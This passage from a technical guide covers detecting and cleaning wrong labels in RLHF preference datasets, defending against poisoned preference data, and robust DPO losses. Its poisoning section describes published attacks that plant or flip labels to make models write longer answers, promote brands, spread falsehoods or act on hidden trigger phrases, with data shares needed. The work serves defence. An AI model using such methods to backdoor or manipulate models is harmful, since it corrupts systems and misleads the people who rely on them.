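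The simplest detector is an LLM judge. Yeh and Li had GPT-4o score both responses from 1 to 10 and treated the label as wrong if the rejected response scored higher. Scoring HH-RLHF this way cost about $350.

Another detector uses the reward margin. The team trains several reward models on the suspect dataset, from different random starting points, and averages their margins for each pair. Suppose eight models give one pair margins of −1.2, −0.8, 0.3, −1.5, −0.6, −0.9, −1.1 and −0.2, an average of −0.75. Seven of the eight score the rejected response higher, even though all were trained on the recorded label, because similar pairs in the dataset favour the opposite choice. The team flags the pairs with the lowest averages. This works for scattered errors but not for labels reversed throughout one subject, because the models learn the reversed preference and give those labels positive margins.

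A committee of existing reward models can avoid this problem, because its members were trained on other data. Yeh and Li used six public models, each of which voted against a label if it scored the rejected response higher. They used two alternative rules for flagging a pair, one requiring all six votes against the label and the other requiring a majority of at least four. Suppose each model is right about 80% of pairs and the models err independently. The majority rule then flags 90% of the wrong labels and 1.7% of the right ones. The unanimous rule almost never flags a right label, but it flags only 26% of the wrong ones.

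Real reward models are far from independent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* points out that 16 of the top 20 models on the RewardBench leaderboard share a base model or have very similar training data. Yeh and Li chose their six-model committee from that leaderboard. The survey of open models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* links four of the six, enough for a majority, to the earlier Skywork-Reward series.

Some filters ignore the label and look for good prompts. One uses a model to tag each prompt and keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags, on the theory that they are more complex. Another uses perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. It divides the chosen response's perplexity when it follows the prompt by its perplexity on its own. If these are 6 and 12, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the prompt made the response harder to predict, which suggests that the two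 don't belong together.

The share of labels that a detector disputes is a poor estimate of the corruption rate. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, ran a reward model over five public datasets. In four of them, it scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. That doesn't mean 20–30% of the labels are wrong. Suppose 10% are wrong, and the reward model is right about 85% of pairs regardless of whether the label is. The two then agree on

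0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78%

of pairs. Of the 22% in dispute, the label is wrong in only 39% of cases, and in the rest the reward model is.

### What removal and flipping do to the error rate

A detector's precision is the share of its flagged labels that are really wrong, and it largely determines whether flipping is a good idea. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, 2,000 of them with wrong labels, and a detector flags 2,000 pairs.

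| Precision | Wrong labels after removal | Wrong labels after flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 1,220 of 8,000 (15.3%) | 2,440 of 10,000 (24.4%) |
| 60% | 800 of 8,000 (10.0%) | 1,600 of 10,000 (16.0%) |
| 90% | 200 of 8,000 (2.5%) | 400 of 10,000 (4.0%) |

Below a precision of 50%, flipping creates more errors than it corrects. At 90%, flipping leaves a slightly higher error rate than removal but 1,800 more correct labels. The calculation assumes that one response in each pair is better, which is often untrue of flagged pairs.

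### PrefCleanBench

No one has a trusted list of which labels in public datasets are wrong, so Yeh and Li measured cleaning by its effect on training. For their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, they cleaned four datasets with each of the 13 methods, trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on every version, and had a separate reward model score the trained models' responses. The table gives average scores for the main methods. Higher scores are better, but they have no natural unit.

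| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| LLM judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| LLM judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Average reward margin, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Average reward margin, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
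| Committee majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous committee, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Keep the prompts with the most tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs that a committee majority rejected gave the highest score on all four datasets. Five of the detectors have both a removal and a flipping version, and removal scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons between the two.

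To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the committee majority had flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had prompts that no response could answer well, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Flipping the label can't fix such a pair. Other flagged pairs had correct labels, and flipping made them wrong.

Choosing prompts by their tags also worked well on some datasets. On HH-RLHF, a model trained on 6,000 prompts, less than 4% of the data, scored 6.72, compared with 6.00 for one trained on all the data. Some of the apparent benefit of cleaning may therefore come from better prompts or from less training. None of the 13 methods removes pairs at random, so the comparison cannot separate these effects from the benefit of removing wrong labels.

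Combining signals may work better than relying on one. Djuhera and colleagues found that filtering by prompt quality or by reward alone was not enough. They used both to build a mixture of their five datasets that was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and did better on key benchmarks.

In PrefCleanBench, removing the pairs that all six models rejected from PKU-SafeRLHF cut the average score from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing the pairs that a majority rejected raised it to 8.48. This is hard to explain, because the second group includes every pair in the first. Removing only the clearest errors shouldn't do so much harm, so scores may vary greatly from one training run to the next.

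### Related graders, ties and other base models

The committee's success could be partly circular, because similar models cleaned the data and graded the results. The main grader, a reward model called URM, was not on the committee, but the survey in *Skywork-Reward-V2* places it in the same family as four members. Cleaning could have trained the language model to produce responses that this family scores highly, and a related grader would then score them highly too.

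Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models. Removal by committee majority again ranked first on all four datasets with OffsetBias, which is not among the related models that the survey names. With the other model, which is from the same family as a committee member, it ranked first on only two, and the uncleaned version of UltraFeedback scored slightly higher. These checks make it less likely that the gains come only from using related graders.

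PrefCleanBench also reports a win-tie rate, the share of 200 test prompts on which the model trained on cleaned data does at least as well as the model trained on the original data. GPT-4o compared the two models' responses, with the same instructions it had used to clean data. Yeh and Li checked its judgments against human judgments on 50 prompts, for one dataset and one cleaning method, and found high agreement.

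A win-tie rate above 50% doesn't show that cleaning helped. If two equally good models tie on 30% of prompts and each wins 35%, the win-tie rate is 65%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had win-tie rates of at least 58%, but 10 of them lowered the average reward. The 70.5% rate for committee-majority removal on HH-RLHF probably reflects some improvement, but it is impossible to tell how much without the number of ties.

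The results for the average margin also make it look better than it is, because Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and reported the best result for each dataset. On UltraFeedback, removing 10% lowered the average reward from 4.11 to 3.99, and removing 40% lowered it to 3.73.

The choice of base model matters too. The next table shows how much committee-majority removal changed the average reward for five models.

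| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +1.29 | +0.14 | +2.16 | +0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.09 | +0.11 | +2.65 | −0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | −0.05 | +1.43 | 0.00 |
| phi-2 | +0.66 | −0.07 | +1.63 | −0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +1.42 | +0.05 | +2.71 | −0.12 |

The gains on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF appear with every model. On the other two datasets the changes are small and often negative. Perhaps cleaning helps most where the labels are worst. However, the two datasets with large gains both contain many harmful requests, so the committee and the grader may simply agree about how to answer those. A team should test a filter on its own data and base model before relying on it. (The gains also held up under most of the other training algorithms that Yeh and Li tried.)

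### An audit of HH-RLHF by comparing neighbours

A wrong label can look plausible on its own and stand out only beside similar pairs. In July 2026, Song and colleagues used this idea to audit HH-RLHF. Their method approximates the Shapley value, which measures what a record is worth by adding it to every possible subset of the other data and averaging the change in performance. An exact calculation would require retraining the model for every subset, so the audit uses prompts instead:

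1. Find the 15 pairs whose prompts are most similar to that of pair i.
2. Ask a language model which response in pair i people preferred, and note the probability it gives to the recorded label.
3. Ask again with one of the similar pairs, j, and its label in the prompt as an example.
4. Calculate the influence of j on i, which is log P(label i, given example j) − log P(label i).
5. Average the influence of all 15 neighbours, and compare the result with the same average for those neighbours.

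If the model gives a label a 60% chance without an example and a 15% chance with one, the example's influence is log(0.15 / 0.60) = −1.39. A strongly negative average means the label conflicts with those of similar pairs. A strongly positive average is also suspicious, because it usually means the model gave the label a very low chance without the examples. Song and colleagues flagged the 8,500 training pairs (5.3%) with the most extreme values in either direction.

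Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most and judged whether at least one of the two labels was objectively wrong. It confirmed an error in 41% of these comparisons, against 32% in a smaller test that started from random pairs. A better measure is how often the starting pair's own label was wrong, which was 32.4% for flagged pairs and 14.9% for random ones. Flagging therefore roughly doubles the chance of finding a bad label, but about two-thirds of the flagged labels were not at fault.

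The audit also missed most of the errors. If Gemini would judge 14.9% of all labels wrong, HH-RLHF contains about 24,000 wrong labels, of which the audit confirmed 3,873.

Some labels are clearly wrong. In one pair from the test set, a user who has had a few drinks thinks they are fine to drive. The response labelled as preferred suggests that they test this by trying to drive. The rejected response advises them not to drive if they feel drunk and offers to call an Uber.

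Many cases are less clear. When Song and colleagues had Gemini, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 review 448 flagged comparisons from the test set, any two of the models agreed on only 60–68% of them. Given how often each model found an error, chance alone would produce agreement of 53–57%, so kappa is at most about 0.3. All three agreed on 48%. Song and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how strict each model is before it calls a label wrong. A team that uses only one of these models to confirm errors therefore adopts that model's standard.

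The method was more selective on HelpSteer2, where annotators score responses from 0 to 4. Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 18 of 70 flagged comparisons but in only 4 of 70 unflagged ones. For example, annotators gave the top score of 4 to a response that seems to have invented its academic sources, but gave a 1 to a response that cited made-up studies in answer to a similar request.

A simpler detector did at least as well on HH-RLHF. Song and colleagues trained a model with DPO on the uncleaned data and looked at each pair's loss about halfway through. When they compared a pair with a confirmed error to one without, the loss ranked the bad pair as more suspicious 71% of the time, compared with 66% for the audit's score. The two methods took a similar amount of computation, but the audit can run before any training.

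To test whether cleaning helps, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on four versions of the data and measured how often it favoured the chosen response in new pairs.

| Training data | Pairs | Accuracy on all test pairs | Accuracy on 142 test pairs with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 160,490 | 68.45% | 69.01% |
| Confirmed errors removed | 156,660 | 68.76% | 71.83% |
| All flagged pairs removed, without Gemini's review | 152,146 | 68.79% | 72.54% |
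| Confirmed errors flipped, or removed if both labels were wrong | 159,516 | 68.96% | 70.42% |

Flipping did slightly better than removal on the full test set, unlike in PrefCleanBench, but a second run with the flipped data scored only 68.55%, so differences between runs are almost as large as the biggest gain. In a more careful test, the team trained five models on the flipped data and five on the uncleaned data, all from the same partly trained model. Flipping raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on the 142 pairs that the same procedure had selected and Gemini had corrected, but by only 0.15 points on the full test set with corrected labels.

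### Relabelling 40 million pairs

The *Skywork-Reward-V2* team gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million, using human labels to guide automatic labelling.

The first stage had eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. In each round, the team did the following:

1. Annotators labelled a small set of gold items. They had written guidelines for each pair and had to use a search engine to check facts and an LLM to run code. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves.
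2. The team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by LLMs and tested it on the gold items.
3. For each gold item, the team retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked data, taking more where the reward model had done badly. If P is the probability the model gave to the correct label, the number was 8 when P was 0.5 or less, and otherwise 8 × (1 − P), rounded up. An item with a P of 0.3 brought in eight pairs, one with 0.6 brought in four, and one with 0.95 brought in one.
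4. Several LLMs labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar gold items and their human labels in the prompt as examples. The team combined repeated answers from each model and then combined the models' verdicts.

The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs without any human work. Pairs whose recorded label agreed with the best reward model from the first stage needed no new label, and the LLMs judged the rest as before. The team also trained a separate reward model on human-checked pairs only. A further filter kept a pair only if its original label agreed with this model and with either the LLMs or the first-stage reward model. About 5 million pairs passed that filter without any new labels. A wrong label will also pass if all these models make the same error.

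In an experiment on the first round, the team measured the resulting reward model's average score on a set of benchmarks. Filtering new pairs with LLMs alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering them with human annotators added 2.3 points. Giving the LLMs similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points compared with LLMs alone.

A second experiment suggests that the annotators' tools and guidelines mattered more than their being human. The starting score was 71.0, and annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it by 0.4 points. With guidelines and a description of each task, they raised it by 1.1 points, and when they also had search engines and LLMs, they raised it by 3.2. Each condition used a different group of pairs, and earlier tests of the three groups had produced scores up to 0.6 points apart, so the gain of 0.4 is not clear evidence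 of improvement.

The team could not afford the strongest reasoning models available in 2025, and today's models are stronger still. LLMs working alone might now add much more than 0.1 points, so other teams should repeat this comparison on a small sample before paying for human labels on a large one.

When the Skywork team flipped some of the 14 million discarded pairs and added them to the training data, the average score of its 8-billion-parameter reward model on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Flipping may have helped because the team's checks were more precise than those in PrefCleanBench. The kind of training may also matter. A reward model has to learn only which response is better, even if both are poor. In PrefCleanBench, the language model first learned to imitate the chosen responses, so a pair of bad responses could do harm whichever one was labelled as better. The reason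 flipping helped remains uncertain because the Skywork team did not check the flipped pairs by hand.

### Choosing between removal, flipping, relabelling and keeping

Before changing the dataset, a team should check the pairs its detector flagged. It can draw 100 of them at random and have two or three people judge each one without seeing the recorded label. The answer options should include "both bad" and "no clear difference". With 100 pairs, the estimate of the detector's precision has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, which is usually enough to make a decision.

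| What the reviewers find | What to do |
|---|---|
| Software reversed or misread the labels | Restore them from the original answers |
| The prompt is unusable or both responses are bad | Remove the pair |
| One response is clearly better, and about 90% or more of the flagged labels are wrong | Flip the labels |
| The detector is often mistaken, and the subject is common | Remove the flagged pairs if a trial run shows a benefit, otherwise keep them |
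| The detector is often mistaken, and the subject is rare or sensitive | Have qualified people relabel the flagged pairs |
| Careful reviewers disagree with one another | Keep the pair and every individual vote |

The 90% threshold is a judgment call based on the calculation above, and a reward model may tolerate a lower one. Relabelling is affordable when few pairs are flagged. At the earlier price of $0.10 to $0.70 per judgment, three new judgments on each of the 8,500 pairs flagged in HH-RLHF would cost about $2,600 to $17,900. Expert judgments would cost more.

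Automatic removal is risky because detectors flag hard pairs as well as wrong ones. For example, if most of the reward models in a committee fail to detect a dangerous dose in a fluent response, the committee will flag a pharmacist's correct label. Removing the pair deletes an example that would have helped train a new reward model to detect errors that the existing ones miss.

Minority views can disappear in the same way. A detector that favours long responses flags the labels of annotators who prefer short ones, and removing those labels can make it look as if every annotator prefers long responses. Yeh and Li acknowledge that automated cleaning can remove minority viewpoints, and the Skywork team acknowledges that its detailed guidelines, which tell annotators what to value in each pair, can do the same.

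The dispute may also be about which value matters more. *Helpful or Safe?* notes that the common version of UltraFeedback reduces several ratings to a single choice, so the label has to favour either helpfulness or safety when the two conflict. A detector that weights them differently will flag that label as wrong.

Song and colleagues protected rare subjects by never deleting a pair that was among the 15 nearest neighbours of at most one other pair. This exempted 2,409 pairs, of which only 39 were confirmed errors. Similar rules can protect languages and groups of annotators. If a filter would remove 20% of all pairs but 60% of those from one group, someone should read a sample of that group's pairs before the team deletes any. As with corrected labels, the team should store removed pairs so that it can restore them if the filter was wrong.

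## Defending against planted preference data

Poisoning means adding or altering preference data to change a model's behaviour. The detectors in the last section flag labels that seem wrong, so they can miss poisoned data chosen to look correct. An attacker's options depend on whether they control labels, whole pairs, or only their own ratings as an ordinary user.

### Altered labels

A dishonest annotator, like the saboteurs in the section on screening, can usually change only labels. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) simulated an attacker who could also see the whole dataset and choose which 5% of labels to flip. The attacker aimed to make a safety-trained model write longer answers, which cost more, without making it noticeably less safe.

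The attacked model's answers averaged 86 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 63, and were longer than the clean model's on 73.1% of prompts. With a less selective attack that used the same number of flips, the figure was 57.1%. The usual accuracy check barely showed the change, since the reward model's accuracy in telling safe responses from harmful ones fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%. A check for length would have worked better, because the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the longer response higher rose from 41.5% to 50.2%.

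Wang and colleagues tried a simple defence, dropping the 5% of pairs with the highest training loss. The model still wrote longer answers on 65.3% of prompts. The attack had raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%, and with the filter it rose further, to 12.0%. The filter probably removed difficult but unaltered safety examples along with some of the pairs with flipped labels.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, showed that such attacks can need fewer flips. Starting from the same 5% attack, they reduced the number of flips by 8–13% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 20–30% on HH-RLHF, though on HH-RLHF the answers also lengthened less. They achieved no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 pairs. Their theory suggests that large datasets allow a reduction because they contain many redundant pairs, so different sets of flips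 can produce the same reward model and the attacker can use a small set. The theory also gives an upper limit on how far a given number of untrusted labels can move an idealised reward model, which could help a team decide how many labels to buy from an unfamiliar supplier.

### Pairs added to a public dataset

Someone who contributes pairs to a public dataset controls the responses as well as the labels. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a language model praise or criticise particular subjects, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. They added 3,500 pairs to SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes (1% of the original data), and 2,000 pairs to part of HH-RLHF (4.6%). Their attacker had no control over training, but the language model learned to imitate some of the planted responses before the reward model began to score its answers.

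The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and tone. It counted as a success if the model mentioned the target in the intended tone in at least 10% of its top-scored answers, and did so more often as training went on. In ten combinations, all with a favourable tone, the model did this in at least 95% of those answers, so anyone who read a few would have noticed. The standard check, which measures the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs, would not have revealed the attack because accuracy stayed at about 72%.

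Fu, Sharma and colleagues (*PoisonBench*, 2024) studied a less visible attack, in which the unwanted behaviour appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. They altered 3% of the pairs in HH-RLHF and trained 21 models of up to 14 billion parameters. With the trigger, models named the attacker's chosen company or political topic more often, by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. Without the trigger, most models stayed within 2 points of a clean model. Larger models were not consistently safer.

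However, a defender who doesn't know the exact trigger may still see a weaker form of its effect by testing prompts with similar wording. In a related attack on UltraFeedback, the trigger lowered Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score by 48 points, and paraphrases of it lowered the score by 2 to 19 points.

### Ratings by ordinary users

Chatbot users choose the prompts and can approve or reject the responses. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that this can be enough to change a model. Their simulated attacker prompted the model so that it sometimes stated a falsehood, and rewarded it when it did. The researchers mixed 200 of these ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with KTO, a method that learns from ratings of single responses instead of pairs.

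On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, false answers rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the version of the attack. On questions about financial news, they rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

Open-ended questions, which are closer to normal use, gave less alarming results. With datasets of up to 5,000 ratings, the model went back to its earlier answers about the animal and the news. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were planted, only 16% of its answers were false. Insecure code was the exception. After training on the original mix of 200 and 1,800, the model used an unsafe setting in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to teach it a new falsehood.

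They also repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO. They describe the effects as comparable, but false answers reached only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. They tested no defences.

### How much planted data an attack needs

Ranking these attacks by the share of data they used would be a mistake, because their goals and the attackers' powers were so different. *SAFER* (2025) cites two other experiments that used even less. In one, 0.5% planted pairs created a hidden behaviour in a model trained with DPO, and the other manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of labels. However, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that an early attack on human feedback needed a possibly impractical amount of poisoned data.

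Fu and colleagues measured how the effect grows. For Llama 3 8B and the company Tesla, they fitted the formula

frequency of the name = e^(143.37r − 7.41)

where r is the poisoned share of the data. This gives 0.06% with no poisoned data, 0.25% at a share of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but for this model and target, the formula shows little effect at 1% and a very large one at 5%. A defence that removes most of the planted data can therefore be worthwhile even if it misses some.

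Researchers disagree about whether a larger dataset makes an attack harder. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) derived limits on how many pairs an attacker must add to force a simplified model into a chosen behaviour. They assume the attacker knows everything about the training and can construct any pair the attack requires. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, take these results to mean that the number of added pairs must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

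By contrast, Hillel and colleagues found that with 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose false financial news 73% of the time. They conclude that the number of planted ratings matters more than their share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar pattern for language-model training data.

The mathematics that Yang and colleagues developed for flipped labels suggests how both can be right. In their simplified version of DPO, each label pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and flipping it changes that push by at most 2β, where β is the constant in the DPO loss. To hold the model at the behaviour the attacker wants, the flips must cancel the combined push of the honest data, G. Therefore

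number of flips ≥ G / (2β)

If G is 40 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 200 flips. Doubling the honest data without changing its mix roughly doubles both G and this minimum. But honest pairs add to G only if they conflict with the attacker's goal. Ten thousand ratings of recipes and essays, for example, don't contradict a false claim about an invented animal. A bigger dataset probably protects a subject only if it contains more honest data about that subject.

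Yang and colleagues can also certify that a certain number of flips is too few for an attack to succeed. The certificate covers only one exact target, though, and a real attacker might accept many similar results.

### Why quality filters miss planted pairs

Planted responses can be as good as honest ones. Fu and colleagues scored their planted responses with the reward model ArmoRM. Those that mentioned Tesla averaged 59.5, compared with 60.6 for the original preferred responses and 55.3 for the rejected ones. For two of the four targets, the planted responses scored higher on average than the original preferred ones.

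The results in *Best-of-Venom* make it possible to estimate how a filter would perform. Baumgärtner and colleagues measured how often reward models agreed with the labels on honest pairs and on each kind of planted pair. Suppose a team removes every pair whose label its reward model disputes. Averaging the agreement rates in proportion to the number of planted pairs of each kind gives these estimates:

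| Dataset and reward model | Honest pairs removed | Planted pairs removed | Planted pairs per 100 honest ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, trained on clean data | 27% | 39% | 1.0 → 0.8 |
| SHP, trained on the poisoned data | 27% | 15% | 1.0 → 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF, trained on clean data | 28% | 48% | 4.6 → 3.3 |
| HH-RLHF, trained on the poisoned data | 28% | 16% | 4.6 → 5.4 |

Filtering with even a clean reward model leaves most of the planted pairs in place and removes over a quarter of the honest ones. A reward model trained on the poisoned dataset works even less well as a filter, because it has learned to prefer the planted responses.

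Someone judging pairs one at a time can approve every planted pair, because the harm comes from repetition. A single response that praises Coca-Cola is unremarkable, but the attack on SHP put its target into 2,750 preferred responses to randomly chosen prompts.

The defences below therefore depend less on the quality of each pair than on where it came from. Researchers have analysed account limits, though for leaderboards rather than training, and have simulated separating training data. The other four are supported only by reasoning and are best regarded as sensible precautions. These defences can be combined with training methods such as the one in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), discussed in the next section.

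### Tracing sources

The 2,750 planted responses are only 0.8% of the preferred responses in the enlarged SHP dataset. If the planted pairs all arrived in one upload, and this is recorded in the provenance data, the pattern is much easier to see because every pair in that upload mentions the same company.

For each source, a team can list the names, links and phrases that appear more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones, then compare the list with the rest of the dataset. It can do the same for length and tone. To find problematic preference labels, *SAFER* uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. This more elaborate method could help when a planted pattern has no fixed wording.

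Tracing preference pairs to their sources takes little work if the team records the sources from the start, but it may be impossible for a public dataset assembled from older ones. Fu and colleagues point out that model developers usually lack the full history of their preference data. An attacker can also spread pairs over many apparent sources. An honest source may have its own patterns, so someone has to read a sample before removing anything.

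### Capping each account

A cap limits how many ratings from one account can enter training. Suppose a company has 1,800 honest ratings from 875 accounts. Of these accounts, 700 gave one rating each, 150 gave four and 25 gave twenty. One attacker adds 200 ratings, the same number as in the main experiments by Hillel and colleagues. If an account exceeds the cap, the company keeps a random selection of its ratings.

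| Cap per account | Honest ratings kept | Attacker's ratings kept | Attacker's share | Accounts needed to get 200 planted ratings into training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | 200 | 10% | 1 |
| 20 | 1,800 | 20 | 1.1% | 10 |
| 5 | 1,425 | 5 | 0.35% | 40 |
| 1 | 875 | 1 | 0.11% | 200 |

A cap of 20 ratings per account removes nine-tenths of the planted ratings without removing any honest ones. A cap of 5 removes 21% of the honest ratings, all from the most active people. The company could instead keep every rating but limit each account's total weight to 5, so that each rating from someone who gave twenty would count as a quarter of a rating. This preserves the variety of the honest data and limits the attacker's influence as much as a cap of 5 would.

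An overall cap gives rare subjects little protection. If only three honest ratings concern a particular drug, an attacker limited to 5 ratings can still outvote them. The company can also refuse to train on ratings about a narrow subject until, say, 20 unrelated accounts have rated responses about it. That would keep out all 200 ratings about an animal that only one user has mentioned. But the model would then learn nothing from user feedback on subjects too rare to reach that threshold.

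Caps also depend on accounts being hard to obtain, which isn't always the case, since annotators' accounts are bought and sold. Accounts that share a payment method or a network address may need a common cap, though this can penalise honest people in the same office or household.

The best evidence on per-account limits comes from Chatbot Arena. In simulations for *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), an attacker needed 557 votes to push the top chatbot down one place, but had to submit 35,000 prompts because the site selected chatbots at random. The attacker would need 6 accounts if each were limited to 100 votes, but 350 if each were limited to 100 prompts. A company that controls which responses users see can make targeted voting harder in the same way.

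The researchers worked with the site's developers and concluded that combining bot protection, login, rate limits and malicious-user detection makes an attack substantially more expensive. Bot detection isn't enough by itself. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports sending 100 automated queries to the live site and getting past both of its bot-detection systems.

### Comparing models trained with and without a source

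A team can see what a source contributes by comparing a model trained on all the data with one trained without that source. The poisoning experiments make the same comparison, but the researchers already know which data are bad and what to measure.

A real team doesn't know the attacker's goal, so it should have both models answer the same few thousand prompts and look for the largest differences in names, links, length, refusals and coding habits. Some of these should be held-out prompts from the suspect source, since they may contain the trigger. Even two models trained on identical data differ a little, so the team also needs a repeat training run to measure the ordinary difference.

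The main drawback of retraining without each source in turn is the amount of computing, since 16 sources require 16 training runs. If the team can already see a symptom and only one source is causing it, the team can leave out half of the remaining candidate sources each time and find the source in four runs. This shortcut would fail if the attack were spread across several sources.

### Separating data for the reward model and the language model

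In *Best-of-Venom*, planted data reached both the language model and the reward model. Training the two models on data from unrelated sources would force an attacker to plant data in both sources.

Baumgärtner and colleagues tested this idea only in a simulation. They sampled several answers to each prompt from the poisoned language model and had a clean reward model choose the best. Early in training, the clean reward model chose few answers that mentioned the target, even though some were available. Once most of the answers mentioned the target, it chose them too. Those later answers came from a language model that had trained with the poisoned reward model, so the simulation may understate the benefit of using a clean one throughout. Measuring that benefit properly would require repeating the training with the clean reward model.

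The defence requires two independent sources, and each model then learns from less data. If only one source is trustworthy, it should probably go to the reward model, because that model's scores shape every later round of training. DPO has no separate reward model, so teams using it can't divide the data this way.

### Delaying the use of user feedback

If a company trains on each day's ratings immediately, an attack can take effect before anyone investigates. If it instead holds ratings for 30 days and discovers a fraudulent account after 20, it can delete that account's ratings before they reach the model. The delay also gives it time to compare new ratings with earlier ones and notice a sudden burst of interest in one subject.

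Waiting 30 days before training on new feedback also makes the model respond a month late to honest complaints. The company can fix urgent faults separately, using examples that its own staff have checked. A patient attacker can behave normally for 30 days, so the delay is useful only if someone examines the data during that time.

### Withdrawing a batch

Deleting records from a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on them. To undo the damage, a team needs a copy of the model from before the bad batch, a list of the records in every later batch, and the settings for each training run.

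Suppose a company updates its chatbot every month, keeps each version, and discovers in June that a source planted data in March. It can put the February version back into service while it repeats the updates from March onwards without that source. If it had kept only the latest model, it would have to start again from a much earlier point or hope that further training removes the planted behaviour.

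The company must also trace what the bad data affected. A reward model trained on it in March may have labelled or helped filter new pairs in April. Users in May rated responses from the affected chatbot, so their ratings may reinforce the problem even though the users were honest. The provenance record should therefore show which models labelled or filtered each pair, as well as where each response came from.

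Old versions take up storage, and repeating several months of training can be expensive. A team can check whether its records are good enough by withdrawing a small, harmless batch as a rehearsal.

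## Training methods that tolerate bad labels

Even after screening and cleaning, a dataset contains some wrong labels, and the team usually doesn't know which ones. Robust training methods leave the data as they are and change the loss so that wrong labels do less damage. They need no new judgments and little extra computation. But each method assumes something about the errors, for instance that they are random, rare or predictable from the pair. If the assumption is wrong, the method can do worse than ordinary training.

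*PORT* (2026) divides robust versions of DPO into smoothing, filtering and reweighting. Filtering is a form of cleaning. The other two mostly change how strongly each recorded label influences the model.

### Correcting for random flips

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that every label has the same chance, ε, of being flipped. Its method, rDPO, replaces the ordinary loss, L(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)), with a corrected loss, C(m), whose average over the possible flips equals the ordinary loss on the true label.

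If the true label has a margin of m, the recorded label has a margin of m with probability 1 − ε and −m with probability ε. The corrected loss must therefore satisfy

(1 − ε) C(m) + ε C(−m) = L(m)

The same must hold if the true label is the opposite one:

(1 − ε) C(−m) + ε C(m) = L(−m)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes C(−m) and leaves

C(m) = [(1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

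Take a flip rate of 0.2 and a true label with a margin of 2. The ordinary loss is 0.127 for this label and 2.127 for its reverse. The corrected loss is

- (0.8 × 0.127 − 0.2 × 2.127) / 0.6 = −0.540 if the dataset has the true label
- (0.8 × 2.127 − 0.2 × 0.127) / 0.6 = 2.794 if the dataset has the reverse

The average is 0.8 × (−0.540) + 0.2 × 2.794 = 0.127, the same as the clean loss. The corrected loss is wrong for each individual label and can be negative, but the errors cancel on average.

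Because L(−m) = L(m) + m, the formula simplifies to

C(m) = L(m) − m × ε / (1 − 2ε)

rDPO is ordinary DPO with an added term that rewards larger margins. Randomly flipped labels shrink the margins that a model learns, and the added term widens them again.

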